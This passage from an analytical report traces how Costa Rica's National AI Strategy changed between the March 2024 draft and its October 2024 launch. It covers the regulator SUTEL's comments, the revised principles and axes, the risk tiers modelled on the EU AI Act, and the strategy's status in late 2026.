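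SUTEL asked for flexible rules, as the workshop participants had. The participants paired flexibility with the rights of vulnerable groups, while SUTEL was mainly concerned with market entry and innovation. Both also wanted stronger public authorities. The participants had asked for a more skilled data protection agency, and SUTEL went further, arguing that bodies with supervisory duties needed sufficient legal powers, money, training and systems.

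#### Changes to the text

SUTEL also recommended adding four principles from the General Telecommunications Law to the ENIA's guiding principles. It attached each to an existing one: non-discrimination to equality, publicity to transparency, benefit to the user to human dignity, and effective competition to the protection of intellectual property. For the first three, it said the addition would not change the original aim.

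That seems optimistic for non-discrimination. The draft's principle of equality aims to protect people from bias based on traits such as race, gender, age or religion. SUTEL wanted the addition mainly to prevent anticompetitive practices and to ensure that later rules treated companies alike. One could reasonably want both protections, but they are for different groups. The case for effective competition is stronger, because intellectual property gives its owner exclusive rights and the draft did not balance them against the interests of competitors.

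SUTEL also objected that MICITT had left it off the list of relevant public bodies. The draft discusses 5G networks at some length but covers the regulator only under the general heading "autonomous entities". The omission is odd, since the same table has a separate entry for LaNIA, which was still being set up. Being on the list would not have given SUTEL any new powers. Its comment on axis 1 mattered more in practice. In it, SUTEL asked MICITT to invite institutions like itself to discuss the ethical and legal framework before adopting it.

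On axis 2, SUTEL commented on the plan to bring AI into companies' production and supply chains. It wanted the plan to avoid creating barriers for companies with small market shares or widening the digital divide. It did not suggest a specific measure, so MICITT would have had to work out what to change.

#### A council without a quorum

SUTEL's comments were not yet its official position when it sent them. Its council is supposed to have three full members, but one member's term had ended in March 2023, and the terms of a second member and the substitute ended on 5 January 2024. Nobody had replaced them, so the president, Cinthya Arias Leitón, could not hold a valid meeting. In her cover letter, she told MICITT that the report was preparatory and still needed the council's approval, but asked the ministry to use it in its analysis.

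The council unanimously approved the report on 22 May, once it could meet again, and ratified her decision to send it. SUTEL notified MICITT in a letter dated 29 May, repeating the recommendations in full and asking the ministry to take them into account. The letter was dated nearly seven weeks after the first submission but almost three months before version 2.6 of the strategy, so MICITT still had time to act on the recommendations.

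## From the March draft to the October 2024 launch

MICITT rewrote much of the strategy between March and October 2024. It replaced the definition of AI, rearranged the axes and added a nine-page chapter on risk. The published text no longer includes the committee that would have given outsiders a part in running the strategy.

MICITT describes the published strategy as a simplified version, so passages missing since the March draft may still be in the full one. The published text refers to an "Annex 1" on the ENIA's links with national plans but does not include it. "Simplified" is a slightly odd description because several chapters are longer than in March or entirely new. The clearest cuts are the account of the five phases and the summary of the workshops. Readers of the published edition learn that four sectors validated the strategy, but not how they did so.

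### Definition and principles

In March, MICITT adapted its definition of AI from a 2021 report by Red GEALC, a network of e-government bodies in Latin America and the Caribbean. The definition described AI as a set of technologies that let machines imitate human intelligence, for uses such as prediction, image recognition and decision-making. By October the ministry had officially adopted the OECD's definition, which does not mention human intelligence. It also adopted the OECD's model of an AI system's life cycle, from design and data through testing and deployment to monitoring.

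The new definition is easier to apply because it doesn't depend on whether a system imitates a person, which is hard to judge for something like a spam filter. But MICITT then explains that the definition covers tasks that normally require human intelligence, which reintroduces the comparison with people. MICITT most likely changed the definition because Costa Rica belongs to the OECD and takes part in its work on AI governance.

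The draft had six guiding principles. The published strategy has seven, plus five "cross-cutting" ones. Human dignity, human oversight, transparency and equality remain, some under new names, and responsibility, sustainability and security are new. Intellectual property and privacy moved to the cross-cutting list, where they share an entry with data protection. The other four cross-cutting principles are gender, accessibility, research and education.

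The ministry also removed the Costa Rican court rulings it had cited in the draft. The March text had quoted, for example, the Constitutional Chamber's view that no policy or rule may ignore equality. The principles are easier to read without the rulings, but the legal argument is weaker.

The new text promises more than the March draft in another respect. MICITT writes that people will always have the right to know when they are dealing with AI and may decide that it should not affect them. The ministry does not explain how a taxpayer would opt out of a system that the tax office uses for everyone, and a strategy cannot create such a right on its own.

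The first principle now covers peace as well as human dignity. Under it, Costa Rica, which has no army, would discourage the use and development of AI for military purposes. In the risk chapter, MICITT goes further and lists technologies for "armamento no permitido" (weapons that are not permitted) among the systems to be banned. It does not specify which weapons are permitted, so it is unclear which military uses of AI would be banned and which only discouraged. The ministry connects the peace principle with the country's pacifist identity, and the workshop participants do not seem to have asked for it.

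### The seven axes

| Axis | March 2024 draft | Published strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Responsibility and ethics | Ethical, safe and responsible AI |
| 2 | Regional coordination and development hubs | Regional coordination and economic development |
| 3 | Digital infrastructure | Research, development and innovation |
| 4 | Smart government | Smart government |
| 5 | Training and retention of knowledge | Training and talent |
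| 6 | Data security and privacy | Digital infrastructure and enabling technologies |
| 7 | Institutions, rules and governance | International leadership |

The two axes that disappeared, on data and governance, were the least developed in the draft. MICITT had listed one expected result for the data axis and three for the governance axis, and the same line of action on data quality appeared word for word in both. The published strategy still lists data governance as an "enabling mechanism", alongside cloud computing and 5G, as the March draft did.

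MICITT built the new axis on international leadership partly from material that the draft had placed under smart government: the search for foreign funding and the work with international organisations on good practice. The axis also covers Costa Rica's role in the OECD and other forums, and in a project to write a regional AI strategy for Central America.

The ministry also corrected several mistakes. It replaced the priority on the fiscal deficit, which had led to the wrong objective, with a priority on public services that leads to the correct objective. It also removed a stray reference to "our results" on American workers and changed the Microsoft forecast back to a growth rate. Some of the new figures also needed correcting. MICITT puts AI's contribution to world GDP in 2030 at $15.7 trillion and China's share of that at $7 billion, which should presumably be $7 trillion.

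More seriously, the October version omits the Comptroller General's figure for the digital maturity of public institutions, which was probably the draft's best evidence of how hard the strategy would be to carry out. In its place, MICITT writes that up-to-date information on the public sector is still being collected, and lists some promising projects.

### Risk and incidents

In March, MICITT had listed five kinds of risk under one of its priorities. The published text has fifteen, from job losses and deepfakes to the cost of maintaining old systems, and a scheme for dealing with them. The scheme has four levels, which MICITT based on the European Union's AI Act:

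- **Unacceptable:** banned. Examples are social scoring and mass facial recognition for surveillance.
- **High:** systems with a large effect on people's lives, especially in health, education and justice. They need an impact assessment before use, human oversight and audits by third parties.
- **Medium:** recommendation systems on digital platforms and AI tools for public administration. They need transparency and periodic review by ethical and technical committees.
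- **Low:** spam filters and AI in video games, which need only basic standards and some monitoring.

To assign a system a risk level, assessors would consider its effect on fundamental rights, possible bias, cybersecurity, how well its decisions can be explained, and its environmental impact. The ministry does not explain how to weigh these factors or who would assess systems. A program that decides who receives a state benefit could be high-risk because it affects people's lives, or medium-risk because it is a tool for public administration. The text is also inconsistent about facial recognition. Earlier in the document, MICITT describes using facial recognition in cities to improve public safety and does not mention a ban.

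The bans and audits would need a legal basis outside the ENIA. MICITT plans to apply the scheme through the action plan and the National Code of Digital Technologies, which it made official by executive decree. The code sets out whom it covers, so a private company outside its scope would have no duty to follow the scheme unless another law imposed one.

The ministry relies on two bodies for incidents. The National Agency for Digital Government would lead the safe use of AI in public institutions, and MICITT's own cybersecurity directorate would investigate failures and attacks with new forensic tools. The division of labour is unclear in places. MICITT assigns risk assessments and contingency plans to "the Directorate" in the agency's list of tasks, and work with international bodies to "the Agency" in the directorate's list. Someone may have moved paragraphs between the lists without changing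 the names.

### Women, children, older people and people with disabilities

The published strategy has a new chapter on "people-centred" AI that covers four groups separately. For women, MICITT proposes checking algorithms for gender bias and working with the national women's institute. The chapter also cites a University of Costa Rica survey in which 40% of women and 29% of men knew nothing about AI. For children, the education ministry would train teachers to handle misuse, and the child welfare agency would guard against abuse.

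The passage on older people covers health monitoring, mobility and courses that suit their pace of learning, and MICITT suggests subsidies for accessible devices. It also wants people with disabilities to help design the technology they will use. The proposals are sensible, but none of the four passages contains a deadline or a budget. Indigenous people appear only in a list of groups that need digital training.

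### Who would run the strategy

In the draft, MICITT planned to run the strategy through regional boards and an executive committee with outside members. Each board would have included local governments, companies, development associations, universities and a member of the committee.

Neither body is in the published description of how the strategy will be managed. MICITT is now the governing and coordinating body, working in "close collaboration" with the other sectors. This may be quicker, since the ministry would not have to assemble a committee before acting. But the draft gave outsiders a seat, while the published text lets the ministry decide when to consult them. If the full version keeps the committee, the simplified version left out one of the things participants would most have wanted to know.

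### What became of the requests

Some of the workshop requests have a counterpart in the published text.

| Workshop request | Published text |
|---|---|
| Attention to vulnerable groups | New passages on four groups |
| Attention to AI's environmental impact | New principle on sustainability, and a factor in assessing risk |
| AI education from an early age | Included in the training axis |
| Retraining for workers | Included, as in the draft |
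| Mental health support for workers | Not mentioned |
| Local computing capacity | Data centres and cloud computing promoted, with no amount |
| A stronger data protection agency | No plan in the main text; two other bodies to be strengthened |
| A national technical committee on AI | Not mentioned |
| Oversight bodies in the evaluation | No evaluator named |
| An adequate budget | Research funds called essential, with no amount |
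| Indicators and responsibilities | Left to the action plan |

A match does not prove that the workshops caused a change. The draft came after them, so the ministry may already have acted on some requests by March, and others were common ideas in AI policy. The environmental request is one of the more likely to have had an influence. According to MICITT, participants wanted solutions that used fewer resources and produced less waste, while the rest of the draft was mainly about how AI could help the environment. The published principle calls for lower energy consumption and less technological waste, which is close to what they asked for. But the UNESCO Recommendation, which the ministry had been using all along, also covers the environment.

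The passages on the four groups match less closely. Participants had asked for attention to vulnerable people, and the Paniamor Foundation, which MICITT thanks, works for children's rights. Either the request or the foundation could have prompted the passage on children. The passages on older people and people with disabilities have no equally obvious source.

The requests that would have limited the ministry's control were the least successful. Participants had asked for a technical committee and outside bodies in the evaluation, but the final strategy includes neither. The March draft had included a National AI Laboratory (LaNIA), proposed by CeNAT and fAIr LAC. In the main text of the final version, MICITT instead refers to a National Centre of Excellence in AI, though LaNIA remains in the glossary.

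#### SUTEL

The telecommunications regulator, SUTEL, had asked for four additions to the guiding principles. One of them, non-discrimination, is now in a principle's title, but the wording more likely came from UNESCO than from SUTEL. In the March draft, MICITT had already matched its principle of equality to UNESCO's "equidad y no discriminación", and the published title uses exactly those words. The principle is still about bias and unequal access to AI, whereas SUTEL had mainly wanted equal treatment of companies.

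None of SUTEL's other three additions became a named principle, and the principles still do not balance intellectual property against competition.

The final strategy is closer to what SUTEL wanted on two broader points, though both changes may have had other sources. SUTEL had wanted measures in proportion to specific risks, and the four risk levels roughly provide that. But the ministry names the EU's AI Act as its model, and writes that the act entered into force on 1 August 2024, more than three months after SUTEL's first submission. SUTEL had also worried about companies with small market shares. MICITT now promises small and medium-sized businesses tools and knowledge to help them adopt AI, which the draft's description of that axis did not. The business chambers could have asked for the same thing, and the ministry also cites a March 2024 Microsoft survey of such businesses.

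SUTEL's complaint about the list of relevant public bodies probably had no effect. The published strategy does not name SUTEL in its main text, acknowledgements or list of abbreviations. The list of abbreviations is incomplete, since it also omits the digital government agency, so SUTEL could still be among the actors. MICITT did expand the material on telecommunications, adding passages on managing the radio spectrum and planning mobile networks, and tying the infrastructure axis to the national telecommunications plan. It did not need the regulator for any of this because it has its own vice-ministry for telecommunications, which it thanks in the acknowledgements.

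### The launch and the English edition

MICITT published the strategy on 24 October 2024. The cover is dated 23 August, but the text was still being edited until at least mid-September. It cites a University of Costa Rica opinion survey whose report came out on 11 September, and it assigns the strategy to a directorate created on 16 September. The ministry therefore had more time to use SUTEL's comments than the cover date suggests.

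Press coverage in 2023 had presented Costa Rica as a first in Central America. In the published strategy, MICITT leaves out that claim and makes one that is harder to check. It writes that publication will reinforce the country's position as a leader in technological innovation and ethical development in Latin America.

The English edition followed on 3 February 2025. MICITT usually calls the strategy NAIS, for National Artificial Intelligence Strategy, in this edition, but sometimes keeps the Spanish initials. The ministry also added Eysel Chacón Cordero to the wider team, bringing it from twelve members to thirteen.

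The English translation is usable but careless. It calls the evaluation held every two years "biannual", which usually means twice a year. In the risk chapter, the sentence that should introduce the factors for assessing a system repeats the one that introduces the safeguards. The Spanish text is the safer source for quoting details.

### The action plan and the 2024 targets

MICITT had meant to write the action plan along with the strategy, but the published text is unclear on whether the plan was ready. MICITT writes both that the plan "will include" the institutions' commitments, targets and indicators and that it is attached as an annex. The known versions of the plan date from 2025, months after the launch, though an earlier one may have existed.

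The plan may have been delayed partly because the ministry had to agree its indicators and targets with the many other bodies responsible for them. The delay still mattered, because participants had asked for clear responsibilities and measures of success, which the plan was meant to provide.

Six of the draft's expected results were due in 2024. By the time the strategy came out, just under ten weeks of that year remained. Two of the six were concrete enough to follow:

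A regulatory sandbox lets companies test new products under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed. In the March draft, MICITT made itself solely responsible for setting one up by the end of 2024 and keeping it running permanently. In its published description of the research axis, MICITT promises pilot programmes and rules for "controlled and secure" experiments. This is much the same thing, but MICITT does not call it a sandbox or give a date.

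The March draft also promised that MICITT, the data protection agency and the national innovation agency would produce a guide to the ethical, responsible, safe and sustainable use of AI in public institutions. The main text of the published strategy does not mention the guide. The nearest equivalent is a general plan for executive decrees with guidelines on AI in public administration, education and health. MICITT does not name the data protection agency as a partner in that work. Decrees would carry more weight than a guide, but they would need the president's signature.

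### The strategy in late 2026

The government that wrote the ENIA left office in May 2026. The strategy's stated period runs to 2027, and a change of government does not end it. But the new government could replace or ignore it without the legislature's approval, because it is not a law.

The strategy's link to the budget also needs renewing. MICITT aligned it with the National Development and Public Investment Plan for 2023–2026, so its last year, 2027, falls under the next government's plan. If that plan leaves out AI, the ministry will find it harder to get money for unfinished work. The first two-yearly evaluation, probably due around October 2026, would be the natural basis for deciding whether to include AI.

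The AI bills that legislators were working on in 2024 and 2025 are separate from the strategy and do not depend on its survival.
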